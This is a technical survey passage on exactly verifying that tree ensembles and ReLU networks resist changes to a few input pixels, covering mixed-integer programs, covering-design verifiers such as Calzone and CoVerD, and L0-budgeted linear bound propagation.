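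The program has to count the inputs that must change rather than the comparisons that fail. Suppose the path to a "dark" leaf requires x_1 ≤ 0.5, then x_3 ≤ 0.4, then x_1 ≤ 0.2. The point (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) fails two of the three comparisons, but both involve x_1, so changing x_1 alone is enough to reach the leaf.

*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of inputs. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) reduces it to a single pass through the tree by updating the count at each branching point. Barceló and colleagues handle a more general model, in which branches can rejoin but no path tests the same input twice. Their method works upwards from the leaves and stores the fewest changes needed to reach the other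 label from each branching point.

Many tree models add up the scores of a large number of trees. The simplest are sums of stumps, which are trees with one comparison and two possible scores. Wang and colleagues group the stumps by input. The stumps that use input i add up to a step function of x_i alone, so the total score is a sum of one function per input. For each input, a program tries one value from each step to find the largest fall in the score. It then sorts these falls across inputs, as for a linear classifier.

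The most damaging value may now lie in the middle of the range. Suppose an input starts at 0.9, and its stumps add up to 0.5 for values below 0.3, −0.2 between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.4 above 0.6. Moving the input to any value in the middle interval lowers the sum by 0.6, the largest possible fall. A program that tried only 0 and 1 would find no fall.

Wang and colleagues checked sums of 20 stumps in about 0.01 seconds per MNIST image on an ordinary processor. The average maximum safe radius was 3.33 pixels for a model that distinguishes 1s from 5s, but 1.22 for one that distinguishes 2s from 6s. The second model misclassified 26.4% of its test images when an attacker could change one pixel. Because the check is exact, this is the true error rate under such an attack.

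For the same models, Wang and colleagues prove that the check is NP-complete under every Lp distance with finite p above 0, including L1 and L2. Under these distances, moving an input past a more distant threshold uses more of the budget. The attacker then faces the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Under L0, every item weighs the same, so picking the most valuable ones is optimal.

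L0 is therefore easier than L1 and L2 for sums of stumps, unless P = NP. Ruan and colleagues claimed the opposite when they compared grid counts. The order depends on the model, however, and L0 is harder for the hitting-set networks described earlier.

### Ensembles of deeper trees

Sorting stops working when the trees have more than one comparison each, because the effect of one input then depends on the others. Trees that share inputs can also need conflicting changes. One tree might give a wrong answer only when x_1 is at most 0.3, and another only when x_1 is above 0.8. Changing x_1 can make either tree wrong, but not both at once. In other ensembles, a single change may make dozens of trees wrong. The number of changes each tree needs therefore doesn't determine how many the whole ensemble needs.

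Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive score is NP-complete. They translate a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables and outputs 1 if the clause is true, or minus the number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies them all scores 13, and any other assignment scores at most −1.

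An exact search still needs no error tolerance, because the thresholds divide each input's range into finitely many intervals and the score is constant within each. Kantchelian and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best single change. It goes through each tree once, follows only the branches that an input with at most one change can reach, and records how each possible change affects the score. Adding the records across the trees gives the best change, in time roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble times its logarithm. This is an exact check at t = 1. Repeating the step until the label changes produces an attack, though not necessarily the smallest one.

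A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can find the smallest attack on a tree ensemble. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each input, a binary variable p_k equals 1 if the input's value is below its kth threshold. The thresholds are in increasing order, so a value below one is also below all the higher ones, which gives the constraint p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_K. Further constraints select the one leaf in each tree that matches these variables and require the total of the selected leaves' scores to give a different label.

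The program then minimises the number of changed inputs. If an input's original value lies between its jth and (j+1)th thresholds, the expression 1 + p_j − p_(j+1) is 0 when the new value lies in the same interval and 1 otherwise. The sum of these expressions over all inputs is the L0 distance.

The program grows linearly with the size of the ensemble, but the time to solve it varies greatly. Kantchelian and colleagues found the smallest attacks on an ensemble of 1,000 trees for 100 images of 2s and 6s. They then trained a second ensemble of 1,000 slightly deeper trees on adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels. This ensemble was a little more accurate and much more robust under L0, but the solver had not finished after a day.

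Training can also make an ensemble easier to check. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues require that thresholds on the same input in different trees lie more than twice the attacker's budget apart, so that an attack on one tree can't interfere with an attack on another. The L0 distance between two thresholds is never more than 1, so under L0 no two trees may share an input. If the ensemble predicts by majority vote, a program finds the fewest changes that flip each tree, sorts these numbers and adds them from the smallest up until they cover a majority of the trees. For instance, five trees that need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 changes have a maximum safe radius of 3, because flipping three of them takes at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 changes.

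*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to trees that add up scores instead of voting. Each leaf takes a certain number of changes to reach and has a gain, the amount by which it moves the score towards the wrong label. The program fills in a table of the largest total gain from the first i trees with q changes. For each new tree, it considers leaving the tree alone or moving to any leaf it can reach with the changes that remain. With 100 trees of 16 leaves and at most five changes, this takes about 8,000 steps.

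The 2024 paper describes this running time as pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in the budget but not in the number of digits needed to write it. It also states that the L0 problem is NP-hard for these ensembles. But the budget never needs to exceed the number of inputs, so computing the table takes polynomial time. The hardness proof represents each integer s in a subset-sum problem by s separate inputs. Writing these out takes time exponential in the number of digits in s, so the proof doesn't establish NP-hardness for L0.

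The model must be restricted so that no two trees use the same input. If 100 trees divide 784 pixels among themselves, each gets fewer than eight on average. Ordinary forests don't meet this condition by chance. In the 2023 tests, any two trees from a standard random forest violated it, because the trees kept reusing the most informative inputs.

### A mixed-integer program for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear once its active neurons are fixed, so a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* shows how to do this for any region made up of flat-sided pieces, which includes the L0 region because it is a union of boxes.

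Let o_i be the original value of input i and x_i its new value. The binary variable z_i is 1 if the input may leave its original value. For neuron j, s_j is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, h_j is the output, and the binary variable a_j is 1 if the neuron is active. The program also needs numbers l_j and u_j such that s_j always lies between them. To test whether the original label y can lose to another label c, it minimises f_y − f_c under these constraints:

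| Constraint | What it does |
|---|---|
| o_i(1 − z_i) ≤ x_i ≤ o_i(1 − z_i) + z_i | Fixes x_i at o_i if z_i = 0 and allows any value from 0 to 1 if z_i = 1 |
| z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n ≤ t | Allows at most t changes |
| s_j = b_j + Σ w_jk·h_k | Computes the neuron's weighted sum from the previous layer (from x in the first layer) |
| h_j ≥ 0 and h_j ≥ s_j | Keeps the output at or above max(0, s_j) |
| h_j ≤ u_j·a_j and h_j ≤ s_j − l_j(1 − a_j) | Brings the output down to exactly max(0, s_j) |
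| z_i and a_j are 0 or 1 | Rules out partial choices |

The scores f_y and f_c are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs. The constraints force h_j to be 0 if a_j = 0 and to equal s_j if a_j = 1. A neuron needs no binary variable if l_j is at least 0, because it is always active, or if u_j is at most 0, because it is always inactive.

If the minimum is above zero for every wrong label, the image is safe at budget t. To find the radius directly, one can minimise the sum of the z_i subject to f_c ≥ f_y. The lowest result over all wrong labels is the smallest number of changes that can alter the label, counting a tie as a change of label. For a colour image, the three values in a pixel share one z_i.

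The program needs no grid because each x_i can take any real value in its range. It also needs no Lipschitz constant. The only tolerance comes from the solver, which rounds numbers and accepts very small violations of the constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues used a safety gap of 10^−4 in their tree program, about the size of their solver's tolerance. A minimum margin that close to zero isn't reliable. The tolerance doesn't affect the worst-case number of combinations.

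### How branch-and-bound searches

Solvers use branch-and-bound. They first let every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is easy to solve. This relaxation only adds possibilities, so its minimum can't be higher than the true one. If the relaxed minimum is above zero, label c can't win and the search ends.

Otherwise, the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value and creates two branches, setting the variable to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It solves the relaxation again in each branch, discards the branch if the minimum margin is above zero, and splits it further if not. A solution with a margin below zero and every binary variable at 0 or 1 is an adversarial example.

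For a linear classifier, the solver never has to branch. Changing an input by a fraction of its allowed range lowers the margin by the same fraction of the largest drop that input can cause. The margin therefore falls most when the t inputs with the largest possible drops are fully changed, as in the sorting argument.

A hitting-set network with four inputs, all originally 0, and one set for each of the six pairs shows how branching helps. The network sums max(0, 1 − x_i − x_j) over all pairs, and the label changes when this total, g, falls to 1/2. At t = 2, the relaxation can set every z_i to 1/2 and raise every input to 1/2. This brings g to 0, so the first linear program is inconclusive.

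The solver then splits on z_1. If z_1 = 0, input 1 stays at 0, and the three pairs that contain it contribute at least 3 − (x_2 + x_3 + x_4). The budget limits the sum in brackets to 2, so g is at least 1. If z_1 = 1, the budget leaves only one change for the other inputs. The three pairs among them contribute at least 3 − 2(x_2 + x_3 + x_4), which is again at least 1. The solver discards both branches, so it has proved the network safe against every change to two inputs by solving three linear programs.

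In the worst case, the solver has to check every choice of t inputs and every on-off pattern of the r undecided neurons (those with l_j < 0 < u_j), and there are up to 2^r such patterns. The exponential running time therefore depends on n, t and r instead of ε.

Pruning usually avoids most of these patterns. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports tests in which every pixel of an MNIST image could change by up to 0.1. One network with 48,064 neurons had 312 undecided neurons on average, which allow about 10^94 patterns, but the check took 46 seconds. For two networks with the same 4,804-neuron structure but different training, the check took 3.5 seconds with 121 undecided neurons and 136 seconds with 546.

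Tight values of l_j and u_j can therefore greatly reduce solving time. In the same paper, computing them for only the permitted changes, instead of for every possible image, cut the average solving time for one network from 56 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

An L0 check can lose this advantage if it computes the limits from each pixel's range separately, because every pixel can take any value in some permitted image. Suppose a first-layer neuron has a bias of 0.5 and 784 weights, half of them 0.05 and half −0.05, and the original image is black. If all pixels can change, s_j ranges from −19.1 to 20.1. If only five can change, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, so the neuron is always active and needs no binary variable. The sorting argument gives this smaller range exactly, since s_j is a linear function of the inputs.

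Solving time also depends on how the constraints are written. The constraints on h_j above are the tightest possible linear ones given only the range of s_j, but s_j also depends on the individual outputs of the previous layer. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, use this dependence to build strictly tighter constraints, which substantially reduced solving times for image classifiers. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for faster formulations. One of its test problems is to find the smallest L1 change to an input that makes a ReLU network give it a chosen wrong label. Replacing the L1 distance with the sum of the z_i, and adding the constraints that link them to the inputs, would turn this into an L0 problem.

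### One program or one per subset

A checker can solve a separate program for each set of t pixels instead of encoding the whole budget in one program. In each separate program, the other pixels keep their original values, so the z_i disappear and only t inputs vary. The limits l_j and u_j are also tighter. For example, if an active neuron can switch off only when one particular pixel changes, it needs a binary variable in the single program but not in the separate programs for sets without that pixel.

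The drawback is the number of programs to solve. If each took a millisecond, checking all pairs of pixels in an MNIST image would take about five minutes for each wrong label. Checking all sets of three would take 22 hours, and all sets of five would take 77 years.

A single program can rule out many sets at once. In the four-input example, each of the two branches covered three of the six pairs. With 784 pixels, the branch z_1 = 0 covers more than 99% of all sets of five. But its relaxation is weaker because it allows five changes to be spread thinly over hundreds of pixels, so the search may need very many branches before it can discard any.

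Deng and colleagues use separate mixed-integer programs, but only for sets of exactly t pixels that faster bounds can't prove safe. How well this works depends on how many sets remain. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, their verifier relied heavily on the mixed-integer programs at a budget of three pixels. It proved eight of nine candidate images safe, in 793 seconds on average, using a server with four graphics processors.

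## Checking many pixel subsets in one call

Solving a separate program for every set of t pixels takes too long, mainly because there are so many sets. In 2023, Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen released Calzone, a verifier that checks thousands of sets at a time. If the label stays the same however the k pixels of a larger block change, it also stays the same when only t of them change, because the block's proof already includes those inputs. One proof for a block of 50 pixels therefore covers all 19,600 sets of three pixels within it.

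Shapira and colleagues, who built a faster successor called CoVerD in 2024, know of no earlier deterministic verifier for robustness to few-pixel changes. Ruan and colleagues released a tool with a similar aim in 2018, but its lower bounds cover only grid points.

### Covering every set with fewer blocks

Every set of t pixels must lie inside at least one block. Mathematicians call a collection of k-pixel blocks with this property a covering design. For four pixels and t = 2, the blocks {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {2,3,4} form one, so three checks replace the six needed to check each pair separately. The first block contains the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, the second adds {1,4} and {2,4}, and the third adds {3,4}.

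A counting argument limits how few blocks can be enough. Each block contains C(k,t) sets of t pixels, and together the blocks must contain all C(n,t) sets, so there must be at least

C(n,t) / C(k,t)

blocks. For n = 784, t = 3 and k = 50, this is 80,007,984 / 19,600, or just over 4,082. At least 4,083 blocks therefore replace about 80 million sets of three.

Coverings usually need more blocks than this lower limit because the blocks overlap. In the four-pixel example the limit is two, but two blocks of three pixels can't cover every pair. If one block leaves out pixel 3 and the other leaves out pixel 4, neither contains the pair {3,4}.

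The Schönheim bound is a sharper limit that applies the same argument one pixel at a time. With blocks of 50 and t = 3, every pair of pixels must share a block with each of the other 782. A block that contains the pair has room for 48 more, so at least 17 blocks must contain the pair. Each pixel therefore shares at least 17 blocks with each of the 783 others. Each of its blocks holds 49 others, so it must appear in at least 783 × 17/49 blocks, which rounds up to 272. With 784 pixels and 50 places per block, the covering needs at least 784 × 272/50 blocks, which rounds up to 4,265.

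Finding coverings close to this bound is difficult. Calzone uses a database built by extending coverings from the La Jolla Covering Repository, a public collection, with general construction methods. Shapira and colleagues report that, for 784 pixels, Calzone's coverings have on average 4.04 times as many blocks as the Schönheim bound at t = 4 and 8.44 times as many at t = 5.

### Splitting the blocks that fail

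Calzone starts with a covering of the whole image and puts its blocks on a stack. It takes the top block and passes the corresponding box to GPUPoly, a fast verifier that encloses the network's output between linear functions of its input. If GPUPoly proves the box safe, Calzone moves on to the next block. Otherwise it covers the failed block with smaller blocks and puts those on the stack. When a block of exactly t pixels fails, a mixed-integer program like those in the previous section either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example, which ends the search.

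Calzone puts new blocks on top of the stack, so it finishes with a failed block before it returns to the rest of the image. If that block contains an attack, Calzone can find it without checking the remaining blocks of the first covering.

In the toy example, the classifier outputs "bright" when its three inputs add up to more than 0.5. The starting point is again (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), the budget is t = 1, and the first covering consists of the blocks {2,3} and {1,2}. The block {2,3} is safe, because the sum is still 0.9 when both inputs are 0. The block {1,2} fails, because setting both inputs to 0 leaves a sum of 0.2. Splitting it gives {1} and {2}, where the sum can't fall below 0.8 and 1.1 respectively, so changing any one input can't change the output. This took four checks, while checking each input separately would have taken three, because blocks save time only when there are many sets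 to cover.

As this example shows, a block can fail verification even when the image is safe. The change that flips the label may involve more than t pixels, or GPUPoly's bounds may be too loose to verify a safe block.

The final answer is still exact. Every set of t pixels lies in some block of the first covering. If GPUPoly proves that block safe, the set is safe too. Otherwise, Calzone replaces the block with smaller ones, at least one of which contains the set, and repeats the check. Blocks get smaller with every split, so the process ends either with a proof for a block that contains the set or with a mixed-integer program for the set itself. Calzone therefore returns "safe" only after every set has been proved safe, and "unsafe" only when it has found an adversarial example with at most t changes. This assumes that GPUPoly is sound and that the mixed-integer solver is sound and complete.

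The amount of computation depends on how large a block of pixels GPUPoly can prove safe. Suppose the margin is 1 and each pixel can lower it by 0.05, regardless of the other pixels' values. Four pixels can lower it by only 0.2, so the image is safe at a budget of four. But 20 pixels can lower it to zero, so every block of 20 or more fails. Covering a 784-pixel image at t = 4 therefore takes at least 4.0 million blocks of 19 pixels by the counting limit, compared with about 337,000 blocks of 34.

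In the worst case, blocks keep failing all the way down to t pixels, and the mixed-integer solver has to check every set separately. Calzone is then slower than checking the sets one by one from the start, because it has also spent time on the failed blocks.

### Planning the block sizes

Checking larger blocks takes far fewer calls, but the checks fail more often. Calzone measures this trade-off for each image before the search by running GPUPoly on 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels. For each size k, it records the average time per call, c(k), and the share of blocks that GPUPoly proves safe, p(k).

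It then works out how best to split a failed block. Let B(k, k′) be the number of blocks in the database's covering of k pixels by blocks of k′ pixels. The expected time to deal with a failed block of k pixels is

T(k) = min over k′ of B(k, k′) × [c(k′) + (1 − p(k′)) × T(k′)],

where k′ runs from t to k − 1. Each smaller block takes one call, and a share 1 − p(k′) of them fail and need further work. T(t) is the time for one mixed-integer program. The calculation starts there and works upwards, so it already has every T(k′) that it needs. This method of solving small cases first and reusing the results is called dynamic programming. Setting k = n in the same formula gives the best block size for the first covering.

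Sampling errors can slow the search but can't make its answer wrong, since every block still needs a proof. The formula also treats the pieces of a failed block like random blocks of the same size. These pieces probably fail more often, because a failed block tends to contain influential pixels, which end up in some of the pieces.

Shapira and colleagues report measurements from a run of CoVerD, which plans its splits in the same way, on an MNIST image at t = 4 and a fully connected network trained to resist attacks. GPUPoly proved 94.05% of the sampled 34-pixel blocks safe and 65.85% of the 41-pixel blocks. The rate for 34-pixel blocks can be this high even though attacks on such networks often need only ten or twenty pixels, because attackers choose those pixels carefully. A particular set of ten has less than one chance in 10^14 of lying inside a random block of 34.

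In this run, the plan was to split failed blocks of 34 pixels into blocks of 28, and failed blocks of 41 into blocks of 33. These are the smallest block sizes for which five blocks are enough. To split 34 pixels, one can choose five non-overlapping groups of six and have each block leave out one group. Any four pixels belong to at most four of the groups, so a block that leaves out one of the other groups contains all four pixels. The same method works for 41 pixels with groups of eight.

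At t = 4, any split needs at least five blocks. With only four, one could pick a pixel missing from each block, and no block would contain all the picked pixels. Blocks of 27 would need more than five. Each block would leave out seven of the 34 pixels, so with five blocks, at least two would leave out the same pixel. That pixel, plus one missing from each of the other three blocks, would give a set of at most four pixels that no block contains.

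### Blocks of different sizes

CoVerD improves mainly on the first covering. Its blocks vary in size, and it derives them from projective geometry, which provides very efficient coverings for certain numbers of points. The smallest example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven blocks:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Every pair of points lies in exactly one block. Deleting points 6 and 7 from the blocks gives a covering for five pixels instead of seven: {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}. These blocks still contain all ten pairs. The block {1} contains no pair, so a checker can skip it and examine the other six.

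For the MNIST run at t = 4, CoVerD used a much larger geometry. Each of the 784 pixels gets a different list of five whole numbers from 0 to 22, (x₁, …, x₅), with no list a multiple of another. A block consists of all the pixels whose lists satisfy one equation,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ + a₅x₅ = 0,

in arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each choice of the coefficients a₁ to a₅, other than all zeros, gives a block, and multiples of the same coefficients give the same block. There are therefore (23^5 − 1)/22 = 292,561 blocks. About one list in 23 satisfies a given equation, so a block has 34.09 pixels on average.

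Every set of four pixels lies in at least one of these blocks. Inserting the lists for the four pixels gives four equations in the five unknown coefficients, and such a system always has a nonzero solution. That solution defines a block that contains all four pixels.

Varying the sizes also reduces the number of blocks. A covering with exactly 34 pixels in every block would need at least 337,000 blocks, about 15% more than CoVerD used. A block of 40 and a block of 28 together contain 111,865 sets of four, while two blocks of 34 contain 92,752. For 784 pixels, Shapira and colleagues found that their coverings averaged 0.92 times as many blocks as the Schönheim bound for their mean block size at t = 4, and 0.85 times as many at t = 5. The bound assumes blocks of equal size, so a covering with mixed sizes can fall below it. However, the larger blocks are more likely to fail.

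Changing the modulus gives coverings with different block sizes. CoVerD had 50 candidates in the MNIST run and compared them without building any. Exact formulas give the number of blocks and the mean and variance of their sizes, and the sizes roughly follow a bell curve. CoVerD uses the curve to estimate the number of blocks of each size, N(k), and predicts the total time as

sum over k of N(k) × [c(k) + (1 − p(k)) × T(k)].

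The table compares two of the candidates.

| | Modulus 23 | Modulus 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Mean block size | 34.09 | 41.26 |
| Share proved safe at about the mean size | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Average time per call | 16.19 ms | 16.96 ms |
| Predicted total time | 21.20 minutes | 27.92 minutes |

On eight graphics processors, checking each block once takes about 10 minutes with modulus 23 and 5 minutes with modulus 19. But at the success rates in the table, about 17,000 blocks fail with modulus 23 and 47,000 with modulus 19. Splitting the extra failed blocks takes longer than the roughly 5 minutes saved by using modulus 19's smaller covering.

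CoVerD selected modulus 23. Planning took 63.5 seconds and the search took 23.49 minutes, 10.8% longer than predicted. The search settled 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels with 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, so each call replaced about 24,000 separate checks on average. The first covering accounted for 44% of the calls. The blocks ranged from 8 to 62 pixels, so none reached the four-pixel size at which the mixed-integer solver would have run.

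### Building the covering during the search

A geometry can be too large to store. For one covering at t = 5, the full geometry has 1,508,598 blocks of 88,741 points each and would take up 124 gigabytes. Almost all of those points correspond to no pixel, and without them the average block has only 46 points. CoVerD therefore generates one block at a time, keeps only the points that correspond to pixels, and sends the result straight to GPUPoly. Each graphics processor works through its own share of the blocks without waiting for a complete list.

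Calzone keeps its coverings in memory and limits them to ten million blocks. At t = 5, it cannot use blocks of 33 pixels or fewer for the first covering of a 784-pixel image, because by the counting limit such a covering needs more than ten million blocks. If coverings are 8.44 times as large as the Schönheim bound, the smallest usable blocks would have about 50 pixels. If GPUPoly can rarely prove blocks of 50 safe, most of the first pass is wasted. Calzone also needs new coverings for every new image size, whereas CoVerD can generate a first covering for any size. CoVerD still takes the coverings for its splits from a database, but these involve at most 200 pixels.

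CoVerD allows blocks of up to 200 pixels, so its planning stage has more sizes to sample, and GPUPoly fails on every sample for many of the larger sizes. CoVerD also changes the planning stage to reduce the number of samples per size from 400 to 24 after ten sizes with no successes.

### The 2023 and 2024 experiments

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen tested Calzone at budgets of up to five pixels on networks that classify MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. Most checks took a few minutes, and the hardest, including those at five pixels, took up to a few hours. They compared Calzone with a mixed-integer program without coverings, which was already too slow at three pixels.

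Shapira and colleagues ran CoVerD on the same networks and images, with the same time limits, for budgets of three pixels or more. Their server had eight GPUs and two terabytes of memory. They ran five mixed-integer solvers in parallel for the greyscale images and 50 for the CIFAR-10 network. For images that are safe at the given budget, CoVerD was on average 1.3 times as fast as Calzone at three pixels, 2.8 times at four and 5.1 times at five.

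CoVerD's gain came mostly from long checks. At three pixels, Calzone was sometimes faster, but usually on short checks. In the four-pixel comparisons outside the hardest group, CoVerD was slower on thirteen checks, and both verifiers finished each of these within seven minutes. On Calzone's hardest benchmarks, CoVerD was slower only for two unsafe images, and it finished each within 140 seconds.

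Shapira and colleagues then ran harder tests with three networks, budgets of five and six pixels, and a limit of five hours per check. They used ten images and discarded any that the network misclassified. CoVerD finished 73% of these checks. Some proofs of safety at six pixels took no more than 42 minutes, although a 784-pixel image has 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six pixels. The 73% includes checks on unsafe images, which CoVerD finished much faster, so the share may be lower for safe images alone.

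Later verifiers outperform both programs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks by using bounds designed for L0 changes. Deng and colleagues compared their own verifier, FocusBranch, to a CoVerD upgraded with such bounds, for five-pixel changes. FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, while the upgraded CoVerD verified 42.5% and 61.4%. Deng and colleagues note that methods like CoVerD need a single block to contain all the changed pixels, so these methods work well only when they can prove large blocks safe.

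## Bounding all sparse changes at once

CoVerD spends much of its time checking changes that the attacker can't make. To verify robustness to changes in up to four pixels, it tries to prove that a block of 34 pixels is safe even if all 34 change together. Linear bound propagation can account for the limit on changed pixels directly. It finds a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin, then computes that function's lowest value over every input with at most t changed pixels. This requires ranking the pixels once, without listing subsets.

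The resulting bound on its own is often too loose to prove an image safe. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues released in November 2026, therefore uses the bound inside a search that splits the region into smaller parts.

### Replacing neurons with straight lines

As in the mixed-integer program, let s be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, with limits l and u. A neuron that is always active or always inactive is already linear. If a neuron can switch, the program encloses its output between two straight lines:

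a·s ≤ max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at s = l and s = u. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), adapts the lines to each neuron and also covers curved activation functions such as tanh.

For example, take a network with three inputs, all originally 0, and a budget of two:

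h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)

margin = 1.7 − h₁ − h₂.

Both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so both neurons can switch. The margin falls as h₁ and h₂ rise, so a lower bound on it needs their upper lines, which are (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₂ + x₃)/2. Inserting them gives

margin ≥ 1.7 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ − 0.5x₃.

Raising an input to 1 lowers the right-hand side by 0.5, 1 or 0.5, depending on the input. Two changes can lower it by at most 1.5, which leaves at least 0.2, so the network is safe at this budget.

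The true lowest margin is 0.7. The bound is lower because the lines overestimate the neurons' values. For example, when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, h₂ is 0, but its upper line gives 0.5.

In a deeper network, the program starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the program repeats the step until only the inputs remain. In the notation of *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), one step is

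A⁽ⁱ⁾ = A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ⁱ⁾ W⁽ⁱ⁾,

where A holds the current coefficients, D the slopes of the chosen lines and W the layer's weights. The program adds up the constant terms separately.

The lines for a neuron depend on its limits l and u. The program finds these limits layer by layer, from first to last, by treating each neuron as the output and carrying its bounds back to the input. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended the method to networks of any structure and proved that the bounds are always valid. They note that a separate backward pass for every neuron can take a lot of computation. Using simple intervals for the hidden layers and a backward pass only for the output takes less computation.

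The tightness of the bound also depends on which quantity the program bounds. *FAME* (2026) describes a certificate that subtracts the upper bound on a rival label's score from the lower bound on the correct label's score. Deng and colleagues bound the difference between the scores directly, which can be much tighter. For example, if the correct label's score is h and the rival's is h − 1, with h ranging from 0 to 2, the difference is always 1, but subtracting the separate bounds gives 0 − 1 = −1.

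### Minimising over a pixel budget

Once the program has a linear lower bound on the margin, it finds the bound's lowest value within the budget by sorting, as for a linear classifier. It sorts the decreases that changing each input could cause and subtracts the t largest. It computes the limits l and u for each hidden neuron the same way, subtracting the t largest decreases for l and adding the t largest increases for u.

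*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) contains an early version of this step. It adds and subtracts the t largest absolute weights of each neuron in the first layer, then passes ordinary intervals through the rest of the network. This assumes that every pixel can move up or down by a full unit, but a black pixel can only get brighter. Xu and colleagues applied the budget to linear bounds on the whole network, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the step to colour images and to inputs with any range.

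Xu and colleagues also bounded changes to text in which an attacker may replace up to six words with listed synonyms. They built a table of the lowest value the linear function can reach with j replacements among the first i words. Since each word contributes separately, sorting the words by the largest decrease each can cause would give the same result.

The share of sentences this method can verify depends on the network and its training. An ordinarily trained sentiment classifier based on a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, classified 82.0% of test sentences correctly. The method verified 65.0% against one replacement and 38.7% against six. It verified none for an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older kind of text model. A Transformer trained with similar bounds classified 78.5% correctly on unchanged text, and the method verified 77.4% against six replacements.

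### The smallest convex region

The L0 region isn't convex, but a linear function has the same minimum over a region as over its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the exact convex hull of the L0 region in November 2025.

Let o_i be the original value of input i and y_i its new value, both between 0 and 1. Define the input's share as the fraction of the available room that the change uses:

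- (y_i − o_i)/(1 − o_i) if the value rises
- (o_i − y_i)/o_i if it falls
- 0 if it stays the same.

They prove that the convex hull consists of all inputs in the full box whose shares add up to at most t. Without the restriction to the box, the same condition defines a larger region with flat sides, like an L1 ball but scaled asymmetrically. A pixel at 0.9 has nine times as much room to fall as to rise, so a fall of 0.45 and a rise of 0.05 both count as half a change.

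For the toy classifier's starting point, (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), and a budget of one, the midpoint from the earlier example, (0.45, 0.3, 0.2), lies outside the L0 region. By the theorem, it still belongs to the hull because its shares, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, add up to 1.

One half of the proof shows that the intersection of the box and the L1-like region contains the hull. An input with at most t changes has at most t nonzero shares, each at most 1, so the shares sum to at most t and the input lies in both regions. Both regions are convex, so the same holds for every point in the hull.

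For the other half, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that every corner of the intersection changes at most t inputs. A corner can't lie halfway between two other points of the region. Suppose some input has a share strictly between 0 and 1. If the shares add up to less than t, that share can increase or decrease slightly, so the point isn't a corner. If they add up to exactly t, a second input must also have a fractional share, because t is a whole number. Shifting a small amount between the two shares, in either direction, keeps the sum at t, so again the point isn't a corner. At a corner, every share is therefore 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1. Since the intersection contains only convex combinations of its corners, it is the hull.

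For colour images, a pixel's share is the largest share among its three colour values. The rest of the theorem stays the same.

The relaxed mixed-integer program from earlier allows exactly the same inputs. When the z_i can be fractions, the constraints require each z_i to be at least the share of input i, and the z_i can add up to at most t. The solver's first linear program therefore already searches the hull, and the solver can't tighten the input region further without branching.

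### Nearly equal volumes, different bounds

A verifier could use the L1-like region or the full box instead of the hull. Suppose a linear function has an original value of 9, five pixels can lower it by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the budget is two pixels.

| Region | Largest total decrease | Lower bound | Share of the box's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of the L0 region | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 22.5% |
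| L1-like region | 2 × 5 = 10 | −1 | 26.7% |
| Full box | 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 | −3 | 100% |

Only the bound over the hull proves that the function is positive. No other convex region could give a higher bound for this function, because any convex region containing all the permitted inputs also contains the hull.

The L1-like region looks like a good substitute when there are many inputs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that its volume is tⁿ/n! times that of the box, and that the hull's volume is this number multiplied by

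1 − C(n,1)(1 − 1/t)ⁿ + C(n,2)(1 − 2/t)ⁿ − …,

where the sum has t terms. For 784 pixels and a budget of two, the L1-like region is larger than the hull by only about one part in 10^233.

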